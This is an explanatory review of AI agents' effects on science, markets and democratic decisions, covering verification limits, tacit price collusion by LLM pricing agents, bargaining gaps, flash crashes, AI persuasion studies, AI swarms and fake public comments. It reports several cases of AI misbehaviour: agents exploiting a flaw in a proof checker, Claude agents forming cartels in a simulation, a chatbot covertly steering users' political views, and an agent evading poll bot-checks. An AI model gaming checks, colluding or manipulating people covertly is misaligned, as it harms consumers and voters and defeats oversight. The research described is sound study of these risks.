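How far AI systems' output can exceed what can be checked depends heavily on the field. Within seconds, the proof assistant Lean can accept a proof or report where it fails. Bisht and colleagues' main example is the search for better battery materials, where a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and only indirectly indicates whether a material is stable. Making the material can take months, and experts may then disagree about what the measurements mean.

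AI systems can predict far more materials than researchers have made. One system, GNoME, predicted 2.2 million crystal structures. Researchers elsewhere had made 736 of them, or about one in 3,000, by the time its developers published. Hardly anyone had tried to make the rest, so the low share doesn't mean those predictions were wrong. But a list this long is of little use without a way to decide which structures to make first.

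Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes experimental validation as expensive and slow, and finds the clearest breakthroughs in fields with good existing data. Hall reports in the *Scientific American* article *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI has helped less in the laboratory than elsewhere.

Many of the failed experiments that could guide such choices are never published. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on chemists' unpublished failed experiments predicted successful conditions for making new compounds better than experienced chemists did. Laboratories could improve AI's suggestions by publishing what didn't work, but they currently have little incentive to.

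In mathematics, Lean checks that a conclusion follows, but people must make sure that the formal statement means what they intended and that the checking program has no flaw like the one Google DeepMind's 100 agents exploited. Mathematicians also want to understand the proof. Formalising and checking the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean took 17 hours, but outside mathematicians had not finished reviewing the 166-page report on it when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote in September.

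*Research with AI Agents* (2026) describes another concern, raised by the mathematician Terence Tao, that researchers may lose their sense of which questions are hard and which would be fruitful when anyone can hand any question to an AI with one prompt. Tao calls this a "flattening of the difficulty profile". It can happen even when the proofs are correct, and a field could fill up with true results that nobody has a reason to use.

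### Disputed credit

In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes. The new system's function was still unknown in early October. CNN (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a team there had shared with Claude.

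Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the search. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (*The New York Times*, 2026). Two groups searching similar databases could also find the same system independently.

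The finding alone doesn't show which explanation is right. A dated record of every human instruction would show how much people guided the search. An outside auditor would have to examine the training data and the company's access logs to rule out a leak. Until such audits are routine, scientists may become more careful about showing unpublished work to an AI model whose developer could compete with them.

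A similar dispute surrounds the Navier–Stokes proof. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on related equations for about a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and posted their proofs the day before OpenAI's announcement. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, Buckmaster said that OpenAI started its run after hearing of his and Alpöge's progress. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts. Even if that is right, a rumour of progress can help a company with ten thousand agents choose a problem that is ready to be solved.

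### What would show a lasting narrowing

The best evidence would come from following whole fields for years, including papers that don't use AI. Researchers could count the distinct questions under study in fields or laboratories that adopted AI early and in similar ones that adopted it later, then compare how the counts changed. Hill and Stein's study of proteins is a good model, because AlphaFold arrived suddenly and provided much more new information about some proteins than others. Experts should also sort a sample of the questions by hand, since similarity scores can be high for questions that share vocabulary but not ideas.

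Published papers omit the ideas that researchers abandoned. Bisht and colleagues propose a public registry in which AI systems would have to record each hypothesis before testing it. The registry would let researchers see whether agents in different laboratories propose the same things, and which ideas nobody tests. Researchers would also need a comparable record of people's hypotheses, perhaps taken from grant applications.

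Scientists often concentrate on topics suited to a new instrument and later spread out again, so a few years of concentration would be weak evidence of a lasting narrowing. The narrowing would look lasting if subjects with little data kept losing researchers for a decade and did not recover even after someone collected the missing data.

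## Effects on markets and economic coordination

The slow part of a purchase is often finding sellers, comparing offers, haggling, writing a contract and checking that the other side keeps to it. Economists call the costs of this work transaction costs. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that they explain much of how economies are organised. For example, a company hires a bookkeeper when finding and paying one for each separate job would cost more.

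Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025) that AI agents could do most of this work very cheaply. If a sink leaks, an agent could diagnose the fault, collect quotes from every plumber in the area and book one. They expect people to adopt AI agents first in markets where they already pay human agents or use matching platforms, such as housing and job search. A family that buys a home once a decade may be dealing with a company that sells homes every day, and an agent that draws on many past sales could make up for some of the family's inexperience. Agents can also bargain for longer than people would bother to, for instance by starting negotiations in January 2026 for a holiday rental in summer 2027.

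Agents could make better kinds of market practical. The deferred acceptance algorithm, published in 1962, pairs workers with employers so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the match they got. It requires everyone to rank their options, which is tedious for a worker with 3,000 jobs to consider. An agent could produce the ranking from a description of what the person wants.

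These savings may not reach buyers. Price differences between shops largely persisted after the internet arrived, though many economists had expected it to remove them. Shahidi and colleagues think sellers may respond to agents by making prices harder to compare. When applying for a job takes no effort, employers may also receive so many applications that they choose worse candidates. The effects also depend on who supplies the agent. A shopping site's own agent knows the site's products well but may steer customers towards whatever earns the site most, and the site may block agents that customers bring. The paper, which has one author who works for Amazon, leaves the overall effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

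### When sellers can keep prices high

Sellers engage in tacit collusion when they keep prices above the competitive level by responding to one another, without an agreement. This requires a threat to punish undercutting. Suppose *n* sellers with identical products and costs all charge the same high price and share a weekly profit of Π. If one slightly undercuts the rest, it gets the whole Π for a week. The others then cut their prices to cost permanently, so nobody makes a profit again. Economists call this strategy a grim trigger.

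Let δ, the discount factor, be the value a seller places today on £1 of profit next week. Keeping to the high price is worth

(Π/*n*)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = Π / [*n*(1 − δ)]

Undercutting is worth Π, so it doesn't pay as long as 1 / [*n*(1 − δ)] ≥ 1, which means

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5, and five need at least 0.8, because each of the five has a smaller share to lose by cheating.

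Most real companies are far more patient than this. At an interest rate of 5% a year, £1 next week is worth about £0.999 today, which would satisfy the condition for about a thousand sellers. Yet groups of even five human sellers find it hard to collude without talking, because they have to arrive at the same high price, notice when someone cheats and believe that the others will retaliate. The worry is that AI agents may be better at colluding without talking.

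*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested in simulated markets whether AI agents would keep prices high without being told to collude. Two agents running on GPT-4 each set one company's price for 300 rounds. They saw both companies' past prices and their own sales and profits, but could not exchange messages. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or price wars. Prices settled above the competitive level.

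Small changes to the agents' instructions had large effects on their prices and profits. When the instructions repeated the importance of profit, the two agents together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. When the instructions mentioned that lower prices usually sell more, the agents charged less, though still more than the competitive price. Replacing some agents' notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war raised prices by about 5% of a monopolist's markup over cost, so avoiding price wars was part of the reason the agents set high prices.

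Fish and colleagues found the same result when they repeated the test with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. The agents charged 1.79 on average, which was 22% above the competitive price of 1.47 but below the monopoly price of 1.92.

When the two sellers had different instructions, the one whose instructions mentioned undercutting earned more than its rival. Each seller therefore has a reason to choose those instructions, which would lower prices, but not all the way to the competitive level.

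In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) used the open model DeepSeek-R1 to simulate markets with more sellers. The table compares their simulated prices with the thresholds from the formula. The formula assumes identical products, so it is only a rough guide to the experiment.

| Number of sellers | Lowest discount factor that sustains collusion | Price above the competitive level |
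|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 36% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 3% |

Three sellers took longer than two to settle on a price, but it was a higher one. With five, collusion never took hold.

Differences between two sellers also weakened collusion. Prices were only 10% above the competitive level when one agent was told to focus on long-run profit and the other on immediate profit, and 7% above it when only one had good data on its rival's past prices. When one seller used Q-learning, an older method in which a program learns by trial and error, prices were 2% to 8% above it. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the larger one led and the smaller one followed.

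These results suggest that collusion is most likely in markets with two or three sellers that use similar software and can see each other's prices. It would therefore be more likely among petrol stations in a small town than among sellers of phone cases on a large website. The design of the market also matters. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) found prices of up to twice the competitive level in simulations where companies choose how much to produce instead of what to charge.

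### Whether anyone punishes a price cut

High prices don't prove collusion, because sellers may have misjudged the market. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, therefore tested what happens when a seller cheats. They copied a simulated market partway through a run, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compared the rival's next prices in the two versions. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that also drops to 1.63 has matched the whole cut. A seller maximizing only its current profit would match 29% to 44% of the cut, so only a larger response counts as punishment.

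Of nine pricing agents that worked from instructions alone, only one punished price cuts. That agent was GPT-5.2 in the set-up that Fish and colleagues had used, and only two of its eight runs looked like a cartel. Some of the other agents charged high prices for reasons unrelated to their rivals. One small model priced far above the monopoly level in one currency unit, but at about the monopoly level when the researchers multiplied all amounts by ten. The unit should not affect a colluding seller's strategy, so the model was probably picking numbers that looked reasonable.

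Tran and Yu also trained a very small model by rewarding it for profit. Versions trained against a rival that copied their last price learned to keep their prices high but never to punish. Versions trained against a rival that kept undercutting them learned to match the cuts. Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. Both kinds of pair could earn nearly as much as a cartel, so nobody could have told them apart by their profits. Only the models trained against the undercutting rival punished cheating, and they did so in only four of nine training runs.

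What a regulator should do depends on whether agents punish price cuts. If they don't, a new seller can undercut the others and keep the customers it gains, so making entry easier may be enough to lower prices. If they do, entry may only start a price war that drives the new seller out. Customers lose just as much in either case until prices fall.

### What competition law covers

Competition law mainly targets agreements. Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* explains that Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and California's Cartwright Act prohibit agreements that restrain trade, such as price fixing. EU law also covers looser "concerted practices", but it lets companies adapt independently to their rivals' prices. Two agents that only watch each other's public prices therefore probably break none of these laws, even if customers end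 up paying cartel prices.

California's AB 325, which amended the Cartwright Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars companies from using or distributing a "common" pricing algorithm, defined as one that has at least two users and draws on competitors' data, as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. Morgan Lewis' *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) notes that companies can now also be liable for coercing others to adopt an algorithm's recommended prices.

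The bill also makes it easier to bring a case. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a complaint has to show that a conspiracy is plausible, but it need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. If ten landlords used the same software and raised their rents in the same month, their tenants could start a case without explaining why the landlords couldn't each have decided alone. The tenants would still have to prove a conspiracy to win.

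For this reason, the law probably prohibits little that was previously legal, according to Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms*. Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith note in *AB 325 and SB 763* that California's amendments apply to pricing algorithms in general, while rules in other states and cities, including New York, have focused on software that recommends rents.

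None of this clearly covers two competitors that each rent the same AI model and tell it to maximise profit. The model has two users, and each company's agent looks at the other's prices, but the companies have no agreement and may not know what software the other uses. A ban on instructions to collude wouldn't help, because the agents in the experiments had no such instructions. A ban on high prices themselves would force judges to decide what each seller should have charged.

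Prosecutors would have an easier case if the agents could exchange messages. In the simulated business contest where Claude formed cartels, for example, an investigator could have read the agreements. Companies can't expect to escape responsibility by blaming their software. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said in a 2026 speech, quoted by Fish and colleagues, that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But he was describing what counts as a serious compliance programme, and did not extend the law to collusion without an agreement.

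### Bargaining with a weaker agent

An agent that saves its owner time may still get a worse deal than someone else's agent would. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent got $100 to spend. The agents then negotiated for a week without consulting their owners. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the actual goods, including a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned.

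In that market, everyone's agent ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic compared models in parallel markets with the same people and goods, in which no goods changed hands. In two of these, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. From items that sold more than once, Anthropic estimated that an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent and bought it for $2.45 less. Half of all items sold for $12 or less. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

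Participants hardly noticed when they had the weaker agent, Haiku. On a scale where 4 was fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06 on average. Of the 28 participants who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't significantly improve prices.

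The stakes were low. At the real market's average of about five deals per person, the disadvantage comes to roughly $14, which few people would notice on second-hand goods. But someone who overpays by the same proportion for a house may not notice either, since most people never see what a better agent would have got them. The result gives some support to Kulveit's warning that cheap personal agents will lose to expensive ones, though the participants were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents.

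Buyers' AI agents may also favour sellers who use AI to write their offers. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) gave language models two descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which they would choose. *PNAS* published a larger version in 2025, and *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) recalculated its results from the original counts. Five models chose the product with GPT-4's description 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people.

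The bias could be a mistake or a reasonable response to better writing. For product descriptions, it looks like a mistake, since people disagreed with the models. But in the 2024 version of the study, the human judges also preferred GPT-4's summaries of scientific papers, choosing them 60% of the time. Those judges were a small group of research assistants, and the models are now old. Real shopping agents would also see prices, photographs and reviews, which might matter more than style.

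Żatuchin detected no preference among the models for their own text. They chose it about 2 percentage points more often than expected, which is within the margin of error. A seller therefore wouldn't need a separate description for each customer's model, since one written by any good model would appeal to all of them. But a potter who writes her own descriptions could lose the sale whenever a customer's agent prefers model-written text. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of using a model in this situation a "tax" on fair participation in the market.

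### Crashes and herding

Markets can also fail suddenly. On the day of the 2010 flash crash, an investment company used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts tied to US share prices. According to a report US regulators published that September, the program sold an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This added no lasting buyers but increased trading volume, so the program sold even faster. Prices stopped falling after the exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds.

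The size of such a crash depends on how strongly traders react to a fall. Suppose that every 1% fall in price leads to sales that lower the price by a further *r*%. An initial fall of 1% then becomes

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*) per cent

The total fall is 2% if *r* is 0.5 and 10% if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, prices keep falling until new buyers arrive or someone halts trading.

Herding can start a crash without a chain reaction when many traders interpret the same news in the same way and sell at once. AI agents could make both herding and chain reactions worse if they react quickly and run on a few similar models. They could also limit a crash if enough of them had instructions to buy when prices fell too far.

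False news is one possible trigger for market disruption. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which researchers generated fake financial news to mislead a trading agent. About 27% of the fake items changed a trade. The test does not show how a whole market would respond.

Financial authorities have recognised these risks but have done little about agents specifically. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike in a crisis. It also considered whether trading models could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. In April 2026, US bank supervisors replaced their main guidance on the risks of financial models. According to Ren and colleagues, the supervisors described generative and agentic AI as novel and rapidly evolving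 and left both outside the new guidance's scope. The new guidance therefore covers a bank's conventional credit-scoring model but not an agent that trades shares.

The European Securities and Markets Authority holds investment firms fully responsible for trading algorithms they get from others, and expects them to be able to explain AI systems. This gives each firm a reason to check its own agents, but does less to prevent herding, because a hundred firms could each have a well-tested agent that sells on the same signal.

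Investigators might also struggle to explain a crash that AI agents caused. Existing records show what an agent ordered but not why, and an agent's own explanation may be wrong. Ren and colleagues found that none of the studies of trading agents they reviewed had recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. In tests outside finance on teams of agents that had failed at a task, the best method identified the agent responsible 53.5% of the time, but the step that caused the failure only 14.2%.

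### Agents on a trading floor

Even without a crash, markets with many AI agents may be worse at finding the right price. Most large exchanges are double auctions, in which buyers post the prices they will pay, sellers post the prices they will accept, and a trade happens when the two meet. The economist Vernon Smith showed in 1962 that small groups of people trading this way soon approach the competitive price, even though nobody knows it in advance.

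*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated Smith's experiment with AI agents. Eleven buyers each had a different maximum price, from $0.75 to $3.25, and eleven sellers had minimum prices over the same range. In theory, six trades should take place at about $2.00, with a total gain of $7.50 per round. The researchers ran the five-round experiment ten times with each of three models.

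| Traders | Trades in round 5 | Average price | Spread around $2.00 | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith, 1962) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |

The smallest model came closest to the human result. GPT-5.4 agents often changed their offers by one cent at a time, holding out for a better price, and many rounds ended before profitable trades had happened. Holding out may benefit an agent's owner when the other agent concedes more readily, but all traders lose trades if every agent does it.

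The rules may explain part of this result. Each round allowed 300 turns, or about 14 per agent, while a real exchange would let agents post thousands of offers. With more time, offers moving in one-cent steps might have met. The human figures also come from a single group of traders, so they are a rough benchmark. Struski and colleagues point out that if agents can miss the competitive price even in a market designed to find it, the high prices in the collusion studies may also be a failure to find it.

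### What live data would settle

Little of this evidence comes from live markets. Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the companies that have begun to use generative AI to set prices. They also cite Adams and others, who found that markups grew faster at companies that adopted AI pricing. Collusion could explain this, but so could better estimates of what customers will pay.

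The data from German petrol stations are stronger evidence of collusion. Keppo and colleagues note that margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted pricing algorithms. If the software had merely helped each station understand its customers, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too. Keppo and colleagues think it is too early for public data of any scale on language models.

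A competition authority could repeat the petrol study in markets where sellers adopt AI agents at different times. It could also look for price cuts made for reasons unrelated to rivals, such as a shop clearing its warehouse before a move. If the other sellers' agents cut their prices by more than current profit would justify, and raised them again once the sale ended, that would be good evidence of punishment.

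Online marketplaces could test how weaker agents affect users by giving a random half of willing users a better model, then comparing the two groups' prices and reported satisfaction. To measure herding, regulators would need to know which model generated each automated order. They could then calculate how often agents on the same model sell within the same minute, and compare that with human traders and older algorithms on the same days.

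## Effects on democratic and administrative decisions

AI can influence public decisions by changing what citizens believe, what officials hear from citizens, and how officials decide. Researchers have studied the effect on citizens' beliefs most, usually by measuring how much one model can persuade one person. They know much less about what many agents could do together.

### One model talking to one person

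*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults each had a text conversation with one of 19 language models. The model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The most persuasive off-the-shelf model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by 11.8 points compared with a control group. In one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

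Facts persuaded people more than psychological techniques did. Models told to supply facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added just 0.4 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

A campaign wouldn't need a leading company's model to change people's minds. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second program to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the effect of an older version of GPT-4o.

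In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI competed against people with cash incentives to win, including four world champion debaters.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
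| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 to 14 |

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it tied with the coached debaters. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can deliver, and might be smaller in spoken conversation.

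AI can also change what people do. In the same study, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. AI's effects on attitudes did not predict its effects on behaviour, so opinion surveys may be a poor guide to what AI can get people to do.

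An older paper, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), found that a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a 30- to 60-second campaign video. This doesn't contradict the contest with the debaters, because the debaters had to type. But campaigns already know how to show a short video to millions of people, and few people volunteer to argue with a chatbot for nine minutes.

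### Persuasion in ordinary use

In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's views if it had to wait for the topic to come up. They built an AI assistant, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants' assistants had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the user's conversations naturally turned to it.

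The fear behind the experiment is realistic. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects.

The secret instructions moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely opinions vary.) At the end of the study, some of the people who had used an ordinary assistant had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. That moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open argument would shift the vote by 21 percentage points and the secret instructions by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

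One reason is that the assistant rarely found an opening. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Rarity isn't the whole explanation, though. The secret instructions increased the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the estimated effect on those who heard the argument because of the instructions:

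0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Passing remarks are probably less convincing than a sustained argument. The sentences about basic income totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Users also rated the secretly instructed assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would be easier to catch, and outside auditors could look for sudden political changes in a chatbot's answers.

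The experiment may overstate AI's influence on political opinions, because opinions about basic income should be easier to change than opinions about abortion or a presidential candidate. It may also understate that influence, because a company could train a model to be persuasive instead of only giving it instructions, and people may become more willing to discuss politics with AI. They seldom do so now. In the last week of September 2026, 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

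An AI system's effect on an election depends as much on how many voters it reaches as on how persuasive it is. If 1% of voters had a conversation that moved them by 21 points, the average shift across the electorate would be about 0.2 points. A shift that size could decide a very close election, but not most elections.

### How AI swarms would work

An AI swarm is a coordinated set of AI-run personas that keep stable identities and adapt to people's responses in order to influence them. It could join discussions people were already having, without waiting for them to raise a subject with it. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in January 2026) describes how a swarm could operate across several platforms with little human supervision.

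Older bot networks posted similar messages at similar times, which is how platforms usually detect them. A swarm's personas could write in different styles, keep different hours and remember what they had said. In an argument over a new bus lane, one might pose as a nurse who drives to night shifts and another as a shopkeeper worried about deliveries. The swarm could also test many versions of a message and spread the one that drew the best response.

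Schroeder and colleagues are most concerned about false consensus, because people often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it. Suppose a voter puts the odds that a rumour about the mayor is true at 1 to 10, or about 9%, and doubles them for each independent source that repeats it. Five independent sources would raise the odds to 32 to 10, or about 76%. If one operator runs all five accounts, they are worth at most one source, and the probability should be no higher than 17%. A voter who reasons correctly but believes the accounts are independent will still arrive at 76%.

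A swarm could also influence people who never see its posts, by getting its text into the training data of language models. Schroeder and colleagues cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that have few human visitors. The network appears to be aimed mainly at the programs that collect this training data. Operators could also use swarms to harass journalists and politicians until they withdraw from public life, or to spread doubts about courts or election officials. If people learn that much of what they read online may be fake, they may also stop believing real people.

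Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that most of this is projection. Their own historical example is the 2016 Twitter influence campaign by Russia's Internet Research Agency, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the posts and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome the cost and slowness of such human-run campaigns.

The persuasion experiments give mixed support to this prediction. Tailoring arguments to individuals added little, and brief remarks had little effect, which suggests that a swarm's short posts might not persuade many people. But in those experiments one model talked to one person, so they did not test whether people change their minds when 50 apparent neighbours agree.

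The necessary technology is at least partly available. OpenAI's test agents showed in July 2026 that hundreds of agents can divide up work and coordinate an attack.

People still directed at least one recent influence operation that used persistent AI-generated personas. In October 2026, OpenAI reported stopping Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false stories for small and medium-sized news outlets. According to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), some legitimate outlets published the stories.

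### What happened in elections

Many experts expected AI-generated fakes to disrupt the 2024 US presidential election. PolitiFact counted sixteen states that had passed laws on the use of AI in elections and campaigns. After the election, Tech Brew's *What happened to the ‘AI election’?* (2024) found little clear evidence that AI had made a difference.

Campaigns used much more AI in advertising for the US midterm elections of November 2026 than in the previous cycle. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). These spending figures do not measure how many votes the advertisements gained.

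James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was a repeated target. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes an AI-generated advertisement from the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee in which a fake Talarico seems to speak to the camera. On 20 October, the day after early voting began, another video falsely accused him of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* linked the video to Russia and found that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated its claims. People who would distrust a claim in an anonymous post may believe it when a search engine repeats it.

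Relatively few voters deliberately used chatbots for election news. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Others came across AI without seeking it out. In a survey by a political consultants' foundation, about 40% of voters said they had received election details through an AI search summary.

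In one audit, about 92% to 95% of AI systems' answers to questions about when, where and how to vote were accurate, though accuracy was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. If 8% of American adults, roughly 21 million people, had each asked one such question, between 1 and 2 million would have received a wrong answer. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* notes that chatbots' answers were also less complete than information from state and local sources.

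Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

None of this shows that AI changed the result of an election, and experts don't expect it to do so soon. *AI swarms and democracy* (Gollwitzer, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts rate statements more than once to find where they agree. Sixty-three experts from eight fields proposed threats, countermeasures and opportunities. Forty-seven rated the resulting 105 statements, and 44 of them then re-rated those that hadn't reached consensus.

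The experts judged that 29 of the 41 threats were likely to occur within two years. They rated false political narratives the most likely threat, and swayed elections the most severe but least likely. They thought swarms were more likely to damage the information people rely on than to decide elections.

None of the 39 countermeasures was judged both effective and feasible. Those considered most effective included making platforms legally liable and requiring proof of personhood, meaning evidence that a real person is behind an account. Both were rated hard to achieve, more for political than technical reasons.

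Schroeder and colleagues warn that politicians may not want to restrict methods that help their own campaigns, and that platforms can profit from fake accounts, which inflate engagement figures. Systems that look for coordination could also silence real protest movements by mistake, because these movements produce sudden bursts of similar posts too.

The Delphi results are forecasts, and people who study a threat may overestimate it. The finding about countermeasures applies to each one separately, so several moderately effective measures might work well together.

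### What officials hear

Officials learn what the public thinks from consultations, letters, petitions and polls as well as from elections. The best-documented case of mass fake comments predates modern chatbots. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies accounted for 8.5 million of them, and one college student for 7.7 million.

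Those comments relied on templates and simple software, so many were easy to group together. Language models avoid this weakness by wording each comment differently. In 2019, Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used the early model GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's plans for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of the comments received, and people who tried to distinguish them from human comments did no better than guessing. Weiss then withdrew them.

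Kreps and Kriner (2023) warn in *How AI Threatens Democracy* that AI could be used to flood public officials with letters. In an earlier experiment, they sent thousands of letters to state legislators, some written by students and others by GPT-3. The legislators' reply rates for the two kinds differed by less than two percentage points.

In 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, issued recommendations on mass comments, including software to group duplicates and tests to distinguish people from programs. Grouping duplicates works badly when a model has worded every comment differently, and AI agents may pass the tests. Checking identities would stop more fakes but could deter people who fear retaliation from commenting.

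Agencies have some protection because a consultation isn't a vote. An agency has to answer each significant point, but 10,000 versions of one objection need only one answer. The greater danger is that officials miss the one letter that contains something new. In the flood example, an official could read the 40 letters from Ines's neighbours in an afternoon, unless they arrived among thousands of others.

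In petitions and polls, the count itself matters. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) describes political groups that use AI to draft ballot initiatives and gather signatures. The signatures come from real people. However, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour, so a sudden increase in signatures may reflect a persuasive chatbot more than a change in opinion.

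An AI agent can also answer an online poll itself. The political scientist Sean Westwood reported in 2025 that such an agent passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch careless or automated respondents. Adding 10 to 52 fake responses to each of seven national polls before the 2024 election could have changed which candidate led. The race was very close, so fewer fake responses were needed than in most polls.

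In all these cases, one person or group controlled a large number of messages. The cases are closer to a swarm than the persuasion experiments are, but the messages did not adapt or coordinate with one another.

### How officials use AI to decide

An overloaded office may use AI to read submissions written by other people's AI. The British government tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The government reported in 2025 that the tool had found nearly the same themes as officials who read the responses themselves.

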